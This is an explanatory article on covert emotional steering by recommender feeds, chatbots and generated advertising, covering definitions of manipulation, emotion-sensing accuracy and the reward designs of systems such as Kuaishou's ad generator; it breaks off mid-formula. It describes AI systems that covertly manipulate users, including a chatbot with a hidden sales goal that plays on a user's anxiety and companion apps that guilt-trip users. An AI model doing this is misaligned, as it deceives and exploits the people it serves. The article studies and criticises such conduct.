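# Covert emotional steering by adaptive content systems, and safeguards against it

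## What covert emotional steering is

Covert emotional steering means changing a person's emotional state, or using that state to change what the person believes or chooses, in a way that nobody discloses and the person is unlikely to notice. It is a possible effect of adaptive content systems, which are software that chooses or generates content for one person and changes it according to that person's reactions. Social media feeds, many chatbots and some music services work this way. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have mostly studied the subject as manipulation, an older term whose meaning they still dispute.

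Suppose someone is scrolling through short videos in bed at one in the morning. They watch most clips for two or three seconds, but they watch one about a break-in for eleven and one about a contaminated water supply for nearly twenty. The app records the longer pauses and then shows more alarming clips. Half an hour later, the viewer is tense, wide awake and vaguely convinced that the world is becoming more dangerous. Every clip was true, and nobody at the company decided to frighten this person. The viewer would probably say that the videos just happened to be grim tonight.

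Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, breaks this kind of process into four steps. The system imparts an influence on one user, detects the user's reaction, adjusts its tactics, and repeats. Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and switches the heater on or off until the house reaches the set temperature. The user takes the place of the house. In Rosenberg's example, someone wearing augmented-reality glasses sits in a coffeehouse, and while they look away, the glasses add a lifelike couple at the next table, chatting about a car they have just bought. When the wearer's attention rises at the mention of the engine, the couple start discussing performance. When it falls at the mention of the sound system, they change the subject. The wearer's reactions steer the conversation, but the wearer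 doesn't know it is staged for them. This is a thought experiment in a chapter about policy, and Rosenberg reports no trial of it.

Unlike the coffeehouse, the late-night feed has no sponsor who has paid for a particular result. It has an *objective*, the quantity that engineers train or tune the system to increase, and a *policy*, the rule, usually a learned one, by which the system picks its next output from what it has recorded about the user. In the bedroom, the objective is watch time, which is a form of *engagement*, or measured use, as are clicks, replies and return visits. The policy has come to contain something like "after a long pause on an alarming clip, show another". *Affect* is a person's emotional state, usually described by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or excited); the viewer's alarm is unpleasant and excited. Affect is not part of the objective, but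 changing it is one way the system can increase watch time.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Almost everything a person reads or watches influences them somewhat, but only some kinds of influence deserve worry. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that the person could in theory resist, and divides it into two forms. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation, in the paper's working definition, is output likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. El-Sayed and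 colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but manipulation doesn't require deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by talking about real recent crashes. The late-night feed works the same way, by showing a misleading selection of true items. Coercion, by contrast, happens in the open. It removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim reasons soundly in taking it.

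Nudging is harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term refers to deliberate, subtle, non-coercive changes in how a choice is laid out, meant to help people choose better, as when a cafeteria puts healthier food at eye level. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish nudging from manipulation because nudging changes the layout of the choice. But that distinction is hard to apply to a feed, which is itself a layout of choices. The 2024 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, also lists defaults, anchoring and framing among the mechanisms of AI persuasion.

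The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse influence that someone has aimed. Defenders of nudges point out that something on a shelf has to be at eye level, and a feed likewise has to put some clip first. The philosopher Robert Noggle replies in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle anyone to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

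Emotion makes it especially hard to tell persuasion from manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses emotional framing as its example of influence that works through feeling rather than the merits of an argument. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, has a category for exploiting a user's emotional fluctuations and vulnerabilities, for instance by raising anxiety through false pressure. Yet few people would call a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs manipulative, though it also works through fear and may teach the viewer nothing new. El-Sayed and colleagues count emotional information as a proper part of sound reasoning.

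Noggle first proposed in 1996 that emotions, like beliefs, can fit the facts or fail to. An emotion falls short when it is inappropriate to the situation, and attention falls short when too much of it goes to something that matters little for the choice at hand. On this view, influence becomes manipulative when it pushes a person's feelings or attention away from what fits. Fear of smoking fits the danger of smoking, but fear of burglary after the tenth clip about burglaries in other cities probably does not fit the risk on the viewer's own street. The test is useful because it allows for strong emotion without approving of all of it, though someone still has to judge how much alarm is warranted.

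### What has to be hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert in this sense when the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. The main objection to requiring covertness is that much manipulation is open. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and peer pressure would hardly work if its target did not notice it. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's real intention needs to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a phone does not hide that intention either.

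Covert emotional steering and manipulation overlap heavily but are not the same thing. A companion chatbot that pleads with a user to stay, saying it will be lonely, is guilt-tripping the user. Many accounts would call that manipulation, even though the pressure itself is not covert.

Steering is covert only if the person is unaware of something, and Carroll and colleagues list several candidates for what that is: how the system decides, how engineers trained it, or even that a system is operating at all. They doubt that any one answer suits every context. The viewer in bed knows that an algorithm picks the clips, but doesn't know that pausing on a clip influences which ones come next, or that tonight's pauses are shaping tonight's mood. That seems to be the relevant kind of ignorance for emotional steering, because it stops the person from discounting the mood or putting the phone down.

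### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from influence. *Process harm* occurs when influence bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, which injures their autonomy whatever happens next. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. Manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as when an honest, well-argued case for a healthier diet sets off an eating disorder.

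The distinction between process harm and outcome harm matters for measurement as well as ethics. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm by how often a model's messages contained manipulative cues, and used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed. A system can therefore appear harmful on one measure and harmless on the other, so a test that uses only one will miss some cases.

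### Four questions to ask of a system

Carroll and colleagues reduce the competing definitions to four questions: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm.

A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues look for such incentives with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows of cause and effect connect the system's decision, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. The incentive exists if a path runs from the decision to the reward *through* the person's mood or beliefs. In a feed, today's post affects the person's state of mind tomorrow, which affects what they click. The incentive is a property of the set-up and doesn't establish how the system will behave. A system with too little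 data or capacity may never act on its incentives, and one with random settings could manipulate people by chance without having any.

The intent criterion is meant to identify systems that reliably act on such incentives. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent when one can understand it as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects an objective, and they take no position on machine minds. One of the tests they review treats an action as intended if the system took it, could have taken another, and had no better option given its own goals and model of the world. Applying this test requires access to that model, which in most learned systems is not written down anywhere. Another approach is to test the system from outside, by changing how its outputs affect people and checking whether its behaviour shifts to keep its influence.

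Covertness is a matter of degree, and asking people about it works poorly because they may be wrong about how the system operates, and the question itself encourages them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues offer a rough rule that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. This definition of coercion seems too broad. Someone who resents an app's notifications but keeps the app has not assented to them, but can still delete the app and so is not being coerced in the usual sense.

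To judge whether influence harmed someone, we have to ask whether they would have been better off without it. Comparing them with how they were before doesn't settle this, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. It is better to compare them with how they would have changed without the system. But "without the system" could mean a chronological feed, random posts, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and the choice can affect whether the influence counts as harmful.

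The table sets the four questions against four invented cases.

| Case | Incentive? | Intent? | Covert? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A playlist of sad songs that the user asked for | Perhaps, if longer listening raises the reward | Yes, and the user shares it | No | No process harm; an outcome harm if it deepens a low mood |
| A feed that learned to agitate | Yes | Disputed | Largely | Process harm if intent is unnecessary; outcome depends on the baseline |
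| A chatbot with a hidden sales goal | Yes | Yes, the operator's | The goal is, the conversation is not | Process harm if it exploits weak spots; outcome depends on the purchase |
| A wellbeing feature that lifts mood without saying so | Yes, if better moods raise the reward | Yes, the designer's | Yes | Process harm on many accounts; the outcome may be a benefit |

The playlist is the easy case. It shows that changing someone's mood is not a problem in itself, since people often ask to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues mention a user who wants a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics, and El-Sayed and colleagues point to the demand for coaching and weight management. But their consent covers only what they asked for. The listener asked for sad songs. If the service found that sad listeners stay longer and began choosing songs to keep them sad, that part of the influence would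 fall outside the request, and the playlist would start to resemble the feed.

The sales chatbot seems the most clearly wrong of the four, but a chatbot can have a hidden goal without using a manipulative method. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates a chatbot's stated intent, such as helping or informing, from a hidden intent to upsell, retain or steer the user. If the chatbot notices that a user is anxious about retirement and dwells on that anxiety until the user buys a pension product, that is manipulation on nearly every account, even if the product is good. The case is less clear if the chatbot sticks to true and relevant facts but conceals that it earns a commission. Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to this in one experimental condition, where they gave the model a covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive, but did not direct it to use manipulative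 cues. Susser and colleagues emphasize hidden influence, which makes the concealment itself the worry, while El-Sayed and colleagues' definition depends on whether the selection of facts misrepresents the choice.

### Whether steering needs a steerer

The definitions disagree most about whether the agitating feed manipulates anyone if it has learned to rank anger-inducing posts higher. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that real recommenders have learned to do this, and they note that companies have had to demote angry and clickbait content. They also allow that supply, demand and the spread of posts through networks explain at least part of the pattern.

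Susser and colleagues restrict manipulation to *intentional* influence, which seems to exclude a feed whose engineers wanted only to increase watch time. El-Sayed and colleagues quote that definition with approval, but their own depends on what a system's output is likely to do, not on intention. Although they wrote it for generative systems, it would include such a feed if applied to one. Two years later, Akbulut and colleagues, from El-Sayed's research group, put a form of intent back by describing manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason.

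Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers nearly this case, an algorithm that tries variations in content and notifications and keeps those that increase a target behaviour. Either manipulation doesn't require intent, or it does and the algorithm isn't manipulating. Noggle expects many readers to dislike both conclusions. Some philosophers call such influence "manipulation-like" instead. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, exerted without regard for whether it gives the person any real reason to do, think or feel as the influencer wishes. A related view focuses on whether the designers took enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. Marcia Baron had already argued that human manipulators need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it.

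A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent can be very broad. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that performs some covert and harmful act once, while trying actions at random, and it seems too strict to call that manipulation. Some researchers instead call all *intentional* influence manipulative, which would condemn software that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more. But strictly requiring human intent would exclude the systems that prompted the concern. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that researchers disagree about where manipulation begins, but still treat unintended manipulative effects as a risk, citing studies in which products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence.

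Whether a feed agitates people and whether the company running it is to blame are probably best treated as separate questions. The first can be answered, at least in principle, from the feed's incentives and effects without considering intent, so the definition of covert emotional steering at the head of this section leaves intent out. For the second, the carelessness view fits best. A company that knows its objective can favour angry posts, and does not check whether it does, has done something wrong even if it did not want anyone to be angry.

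### Whether kind steering is wrong

In the wellbeing case, an app detects that a user is low and brings forward funny and gentle posts. The user feels better and never learns why. Some definitions do not count this as manipulation. Anne Barnhill's, for example, requires that the influence typically or probably work against the person's self-interest. On Noggle's 1996 view, the answer depends on why the user felt low. If the mood came from an evening of catastrophic thinking, the app has moved the emotion closer to what the facts warrant, but if it was a fair response to a bad job or marriage, the app has dulled a feeling that the user had reason to act on.

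Suppose the wellbeing feature does count as manipulation. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms its victims, manipulation that helped them would not be even partly wrong, and few philosophers accept that. A common position is that manipulation always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Noggle imagines a man who uses a manipulative tactic to keep a friend from going back to an abusive partner. He may well be justified, but an honest way would still have been better. By that standard, the wellbeing feature is hard to justify, since there is usually an honest alternative, such as asking users at sign-up or putting a switch in the settings. Justifying secrecy would require the further claim that the feature stops working once people know about it, which a company could test.

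Some philosophers disagree. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves its target free to choose, so its wrongness has little to do with autonomy. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some independent right. On her view, the wrongness of covert emotional steering depends on whether people have a right not to have their moods adjusted. Shlomo Cohen goes furthest and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He points out that people soothe each other's insecurities by non-rational means every day, and that social life would be worse if they stopped.

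Cohen's point is a good one about friends and colleagues, but it applies poorly to software. Two people in conversation can usually read each other, and either can try to influence the other in return or object to being manipulated. Rosenberg observes that an AI agent may be able to assess a user's emotions from words, voice and face, while any emotion the agent displays is fabricated and gives the user no information. A user whose mood an app is lifting therefore has no way to notice if the app's objective changes from wellbeing to watch time.

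## How a system reads mood and adjusts content, pacing and tone

A system that steers someone's mood needs some sign of how the person is reacting and something it can change in response. Phones and watches supply many signs, such as the length of a pause or heart rate, but most are weak evidence of what a person feels. Even so, a system can exploit a mood without identifying it correctly.

### Pauses, skips and screen time

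Every feed can record how long a person stays on an item, known as dwell time, and which items they skip. A long dwell time suggests attention, but it can also result from a badly placed caption or a phone left on a table, and even real attention may reflect either fascination or dread. To infer feelings more accurately, researchers combine many such signals and compare the result with what people report about themselves.

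Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and collected phone logs, smartwatch readings and ratings of 1,445 social media sessions. They trained a model to predict, before a session began, whether the person would regret it more than usual. Regret is a judgement about a choice and not quite a mood, but the study gives some idea of how much a system can infer about a person's reactions from phone logs. They measured the model's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen regretted session above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing would score 0.5. Using phone logs alone, the model scored 0.54 on people it had no data about, and 0.73 once it had trained on a person's own sessions.

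The higher score probably overstates how well the model performs. The team shuffled each person's sessions before dividing them into training and test sets, and two of the strongest predictors, the previous day's screen time and the day of the study, are the same for every session on a given day. The model could therefore learn from some of Tuesday's sessions that Tuesday was a bad day, and use that to predict the rest of Tuesday's sessions. Even so, it reached 0.70 for only five of the 21 participants.

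In the same study, session length was a poor guide to a person's reaction, correlating only weakly with regret (0.20). The gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they thought they had spent correlated more strongly (0.48), but a feed can't measure what someone meant to do.

Emotion during scrolling may be easier to detect than regret is to predict. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Gebhardt and colleagues, who classified up to eight emotional states while people scrolled and found that behaviour alone was enough for robust detection. They also cite Meegahapola and colleagues, who studied 678 participants with 329,000 self-reports and found that partly personalised models substantially outperformed a single model for everyone. A person's own history made a large difference both in that study and in the one by Ahmed and colleagues. A platform that has logged someone for years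 has far more of that history than a one-week study could collect.

### Words

What people type is more direct evidence of mood than how they scroll, but it is still easy to misread. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected social media posts from 1,101 people, who labelled the emotion each of their own posts expressed. Other people then read 1,440 of the posts and guessed the author's label. Individual readers averaged an F1 score of 0.47, and a model trained on text and images averaged 0.51. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader or model misses an emotion or sees one that isn't there. Joy and sadness were the easiest emotions for readers to identify, and surprise was the hardest.

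Readers agreed with one another (0.57) more than they agreed with the author. This is a problem for emotion detection in general, because readers label most text datasets. A model trained on such labels learns how a post strikes strangers, which may differ from what the author felt or meant. The pictures contributed little to the model's result, since the score barely changed when the researchers swapped in random images.

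The mismatch also appears in live chat. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' labels of their own emotions in customer-service conversations with outside annotators' labels of the same messages. Agreement averaged 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Counting cheerful and gloomy words does even worse, since those counts correlate only very weakly with people's scores on a standard emotion questionnaire.

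Bagdon and colleagues found that readers did much better when they correctly understood the event behind a post. A chatbot may therefore have an advantage over a feed here, because users often tell it what happened.

### Voice and face

Listeners treat the pitch, speed and loudness of speech as signs of arousal, and models trained on listeners' ratings learn to do the same. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips rated by outside listeners, then tested them on recordings that the speakers had also rated themselves. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. On unscripted monologues, the audio model's arousal scores agreed moderately with other listeners' ratings (0.48) and hardly at all with the speakers' own (0.03). For valence, most models' agreement with the speakers was between 0.26 and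 0.34.

The result for arousal was better in acted conversations (0.53), but those speakers rated themselves later, while watching the recording, so they too were partly judging from the outside.

The exception is speech about something that matters to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score each monologue for personal significance. The best model's agreement with speakers on valence rose to 0.8 in the most significant group and fell to about zero in the least significant groups. If that finding holds up, voice software will read people best when they are talking about subjects like a divorce or a diagnosis. Companion apps invite these conversations, and people are likely to be most open to influence during them.

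Facial expressions are a less reliable guide to emotion than many people assume. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. Similar facial movements can also accompany different emotions. Someone may scowl because they are concentrating, and plenty of angry people don't scowl. Software can detect a scowl from the position of facial muscles, but inferring anger from it requires evidence about the person and the setting.

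Averages over many expressions may still be useful. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues at Google Research, 2025) measured candid smiles during ordinary phone use. On days when people smiled more intensely, they tended to be more active and get more light, though both associations were small. Such a measure could help researchers study wellbeing across a population, but a feed could not use it to interpret a single half-smile at one clip.

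### Wearable sensors

A smartwatch measures heart rate, movement and sometimes the skin's temperature or electrical conductance. These all change with stress, but also with exercise, caffeine and excitement. According to the review *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, bodily and felt stress are related but distinct processes on different timescales, and are often only modestly correlated. Variation in the time between heartbeats tends to fall as felt stress rises, but the relationship is often small in the studies of daily life summarised in *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors*.

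A product's label can be misleading. The review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* describes a study in which the stress score on Garmin watches was associated with moderately and highly intense positive moods, but not with agitated negative ones. An app that treated a high score as a sign of distress would often try to comfort someone who was in a good mood.

Some studies report much better figures. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* lists one with 32 teachers that reached up to 100% accuracy, and one with 30 students solving Sudoku puzzles that reached 95–99%. But each participant gave only three stress ratings, one for each set situation, such as a noisy room or a calm one. A model can do well on such a test by telling the situations apart, which may be of little use in daily life. In Ahmed and colleagues'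 week-long study, adding watch data to the phone logs raised the average AUC for known users from 0.73 to 0.74.

### Using a mood without naming it

These accuracy figures matter much more for an app that promises to notice when its user is sad than for a feed optimized for watch time. The feed only has to predict what a person will watch next, and mood can help with that prediction even if the system never labels the person's mood.

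Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the simplest version, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and a higher total means a higher predicted interest. Suppose each list has two numbers, and the late-night viewer from the previous section has (0.9, 0.2), based on recent behaviour. A clip about a break-in has (0.8, 0.1) and a soup recipe has (0.1, 0.9). The break-in scores 0.74 and the soup 0.27, so the break-in plays next. By breakfast the viewer's numbers have shifted to (0.2, 0.7), so the soup now scores higher, at 0.65 to the break-in's 0.23.

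Someone who studied the first number might notice that it rises when the viewer is anxious. The engineers never asked for a measure of anxiety, but training produced one because it improved the predictions. Real systems use hundreds of numbers, and a mood may affect many of them slightly, so even the engineers may be unable to tell which ones reflect it.

A feed might learn to exploit mood even if emotion detectors perform poorly. Finding out whether a particular feed does so would require examining its learned profiles or testing how it responds to users in different moods. This possibility also complicates legal limits on emotion recognition, because such a system never produces an emotion label that the law could regulate.

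### Recommenders that use emotion openly

Other systems estimate emotion on purpose. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviewed 207 papers on recommenders that take account of attitudes, emotions or moods. It follows the psychologist Klaus Scherer in treating an emotion as a short, intense response to something in particular, and a mood as a longer and more diffuse state. In a feed, brief annoyance at one clip may call for a different next clip, while a low mood could affect what someone watches all week.

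Hasan and Bunescu describe a general design in which one part of the system estimates the user's state from behaviour, text, facial expressions or the user's own report. Another part labels the emotional character of each item, for instance from its colours, music or reviews. An ordinary recommender then lists candidates, and the system reorders them to suit the user's state.

The survey doesn't define what suits the user. Its examples include nostalgic films for someone who is lonely and calming content after a stressful event. The calming content is meant to change the user's mood, while the nostalgic films might relieve loneliness or deepen it. The system's objective, rather than its estimate of mood, determines which way it will steer the user.

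*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an emotion-aware feed meant to help people recover from low moods. The researchers simulated 1,000 users and 1,000 videos over 30 days, with no human participants. They drew each user's scrolling, watching and liking from statistical distributions chosen to resemble real social media use. An algorithm sorted the 30,000 daily records into five clusters of similar behaviour, and the researchers named each cluster based on earlier literature.

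| Behaviour in the cluster | Label |
|---|---|
| Frequent interaction and steady viewing | Happy |
| Bursts of likes and shares | Excited |
| Passive use and low engagement | Disappointed |
| A lot of scrolling but little watching | Stressed |
| No activity | Churned (the user has left) |

A separate rule also labels a user as stressed after a sharp drop in engagement. Nobody checked these labels against felt emotion, which would have been impossible because the users were simulated. Someone who scrolls a lot and watches little may be stressed, but may also be bored, choosy or looking for a particular video.

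The labels also count heavy users of the app as happy and anyone who suddenly uses it much less as stressed, even if they have gone on holiday. This assumption suits a platform, because a system rewarded for making users "happy" is then rewarded partly for making them use the app more.

Jain and colleagues next trained a neural network to predict the labels, and it was right about 98.3% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the much lower accuracies achieved with voices or posts, because the researchers had derived the labels from behavioural records. It does not measure whether a user labelled "stressed" would feel stressed.

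The predicted labels decide which of two policies chooses the next video. Normally, a standard model ranks the 1,000 videos by the probability that the user will watch them and serves the top one. After three or more consecutive days of mostly negative or neutral labels, a second policy takes over. The researchers trained this one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. In simplified notation, the reward is:

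R = E + α × M + β × C

E is engagement, such as watch time. M is a bonus added when a user's label moves from negative to neutral or positive. C rewards improvements in the behaviours that a causal-discovery algorithm had linked to the next day's label. α and β set the weights of M and C.

In the simulation, the combined system reduced the average number of negative days from 5.22 with the engagement model alone to 2.14, and lost only 2.25% of the engagement reward. But in another comparison in the same paper, users had 14.98 negative days with the combined system and 15.45 without the emotion bonus, a much smaller benefit. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. In the second comparison, users also recovered very slightly faster without the bonus.

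So the study is poor evidence that such a feed would make anyone feel better, and is more useful as a guide to building one. A large platform could easily put together everything in it, from behaviour logs to a rule for switching policies. If the labels reflected how people felt, an operator could use the same design to keep people low by giving the bonus for the opposite change of label. Even the intended version would resemble the secret wellbeing feature discussed in the previous section unless the operator told people about it. Jain and colleagues say that any real deployment should include consent, transparency and user controls.

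### Choosing the item and the moment

Like most recommenders, Jain and colleagues' feed can only choose from existing videos. That already gives a system some control over pace and tone. It can follow one frantic ten-second clip with another, or with a slow film of someone restoring a chair. But it can't show a calmer version of the frantic clip unless somebody has made one.

A system can also influence people by changing when it delivers content, even if the content stays the same. Ahmed and colleagues cite research by Mishra and colleagues in which people were up to 40% more receptive to health prompts timed using contextual signals than to prompts sent at random times. They also describe Sense2Stop, which used a wearable to decide when to offer help with stress. Both projects aimed to help people, but a shopping app could use similar signals to send offers late in the evening, when a particular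 customer tends to give in. These studies don't show that any app does this.

### Generating a video to fit the viewer

Generative systems can make new content instead of only selecting from an existing pool. The most detailed account of one in commercial use comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose platform has more than 400 million daily users. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company makes video advertisements to match what it predicts each user wants to see.

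The system first separates what a video is about from how it feels to watch. A model produces one embedding for content (the things and topics in the video) and another for "creative" attributes (style, rhythm and atmosphere). Training penalises overlap between the two. The system then turns each embedding into a short series of codes. The first code picks the nearest of 8,192 typical patterns, and each later code corrects some of the remaining difference. Because the content and style codes are separate, the system can in principle keep the subject and change the mood or tempo.

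A second model predicts which codes a user will respond to next. Its inputs include the user's age, gender, region and device, and a history of what they have seen, clicked, watched and bought. It is similar to a language model, but it predicts the next video code instead of the next word.

A third model translates the predicted codes into instructions for each shot, covering scene composition, camera movement, pacing and visual style. For an advertisement, it also receives information about the product. This step gives the system direct control over tempo, because it turns a preference for a certain rhythm, inferred from past behaviour, into an instruction about how to film and cut a new video.

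A language model then produces the video in three steps. It first plans the scenes and sets when each begins and ends, then adds speech and music timed to the scene changes, and finally adds subtitles, effects and a call to action, such as a prompt to buy. It can review and revise its work up to twice. One of the paper's examples targets a woman aged 25 to 34 whose interests include baby care, household essentials and good-value shopping.

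Cheng and colleagues train the system on a reward that puts users' responses first. With the symbols simplified, the formula is:

R = F − w₁ × max(0, t₁ − A) − w₂ × max(0, t₂ − Q)

F stands for user feedback. It combines real clicks, likes, saves and purchases with estimates from the company's existing ranking models, because real responses are rare and arrive late. A measures how well the output matches the predicted interests, and Q measures the quality of the picture, sound and effects. Each has a minimum target, t₁ or t₂. The system applies a penalty only if a video falls short of a target, subtracting the shortfall multiplied by a weight, w₁ or w₂, which it adjusts during training.

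For example, suppose a video scores 0.60 for feedback and meets the quality target, but its interest match is 0.7 against a target of 0.8. With a weight of 2, the 0.1 shortfall becomes a penalty of 0.2, which reduces the reward to 0.40. Raising the match to 0.8 would remove the penalty, but raising it further to 0.9 would add nothing. Once a video has met both targets, only a stronger response from users can increase its reward.

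The reward formula does not include how the viewer feels. If a version of a video with an uneasy atmosphere and quick cuts sold more than a pleasant one, it would earn a higher reward, provided that both met the targets. The company does consider emotion when it grades finished videos, using a checklist separate from the training reward. Videos earn credit for opening with suspense or a "pain point", for an urgent call to action and for effective emotional sound effects.

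Kuaishou tested the system on live advertising traffic. The full system earned 1.87% more advertising revenue than a strong baseline that already predicted codes but only retrieved existing videos, and 5.46% more than an older kind of recommender. Even the smaller gain could be worth a lot of money to a platform of this size.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the whole 1.87% revenue gain to personalised generation, but their results suggest that about half came from elsewhere. The separate codes for content and style raised revenue by 0.90% while the system was still choosing from existing videos. The remaining gain of roughly one percentage point came when the shot instructions, the generated videos and the new reward were introduced at the same time, so the test can't isolate how much came from pacing or atmosphere.

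For now, Kuaishou generates videos shortly ahead of demand and stores them by code, because producing a video takes about three minutes. Predicting the codes takes only about a tenth of a second. If a stored video has the right content but the wrong style, the system shows it anyway and adds the missing version to a queue. Anyone with the same predicted codes can receive the same video, so the result is less individual than it sounds.

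The published tests cover only advertising, and they measure revenue, not mood. The atmosphere code describes the video, and the system doesn't explicitly estimate the viewer's emotional state. Kuaishou has shown that a company can learn preferences for style and rhythm from behaviour, turn them into new videos and make money from the result, but nobody has shown whether those videos change how people feel.

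### Adjusting during a video or a conversation

*NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would revise the hook, pacing or tone of each advertisement according to how the viewer reacted to the previous one. If someone swiped away early, the next version would be faster and more informative. The paper also suggests showing a ready-made opening and generating the rest of the video in response to the viewer's behaviour as it plays. This would be much closer than Kuaishou's three-minute process to the instant feedback loop that Rosenberg warns about.

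The proposal also includes stories that develop over several advertisements. In an example for an espresso machine, the first advertisement reminds the viewer of rushing out on a weekday and having to wait for coffee. The second offers a cosy routine at home, the third a relaxed weekend brunch, and the last gives the product details and a stronger push to buy. Each could pass as ordinary advertising, but the sequence first raises a small frustration and then sells relief from it. A viewer who sees the advertisements days apart may not connect them.

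NextAds has not been deployed, but Xu and colleagues tested parts of it with existing models on two tasks, each using 250 pairings of users and products. For stand-alone advertisements, the personalised versions scored 7.12 out of 10 for matching the user's taste in presentation, including tone, against 1.77 for generic ones. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the scores, so the result shows that current models can tailor tone in a way that a second model recognises, but not that people would notice or buy more. Xu and colleagues warn that detailed profiles may reveal sensitive traits that users never disclosed, and that learning what works on each person may lead to undue influence.

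Conversation makes this kind of adjustment easy because the system produces something new at every turn. A chatbot built on a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If the user sounds anxious, the reply is likely to change, even without a separate component to detect anxiety. The change might help, such as shorter sentences and a calmer tone, or it might exploit the user's worry, as with the pension-selling chatbot in the previous section.

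A system that speaks can also adjust its speed, pitch and warmth. The persuasive agents that Rosenberg imagines might copy the user's speech rhythm and intonation, since people tend to feel closer to someone who mirrors them. An animated agent could also blend some of the user's features into its face, which research has found to increase trust. El-Tawil and colleagues' results suggest that these agents would often misjudge arousal from a voice. But, like a feed, an agent might not need to identify the emotion correctly if it could learn which tone kept a particular person talking.

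At least one company has advertised something similar as a benefit. Hume AI launched its Empathic Voice Interface in 2024, describing it as software that measures a speaker's tone of voice and uses it to guide what it says and how. This describes only the intended design, and the accuracy problems with voice apply here too. A product can also play on emotion without detecting it. For example, a companion app can answer every user's goodbye with the same guilt-inducing plea, a tactic examined in experiments later in this report.

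## Why training for engagement can produce steering

Alarming the viewer was one way for the late-night feed to raise watch time, even though nobody had instructed it to do so. Whether training produces this behavior depends partly on how far into the future the system optimizes, and partly on how its engineers choose between versions.

### Recommendation as a series of choices

To train a recommender by reinforcement learning, engineers have to describe recommendation as a series of choices. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) divides that description into four parts. The *state* is the user and their history with the system, the *action* is the item it recommends, the *reward* is the user's feedback, and the *transition* is the recommendation's effect on the state. Mood is part of the state because it affects how the user reacts to the next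 item.

Training searches for the policy with the highest average value of this total:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

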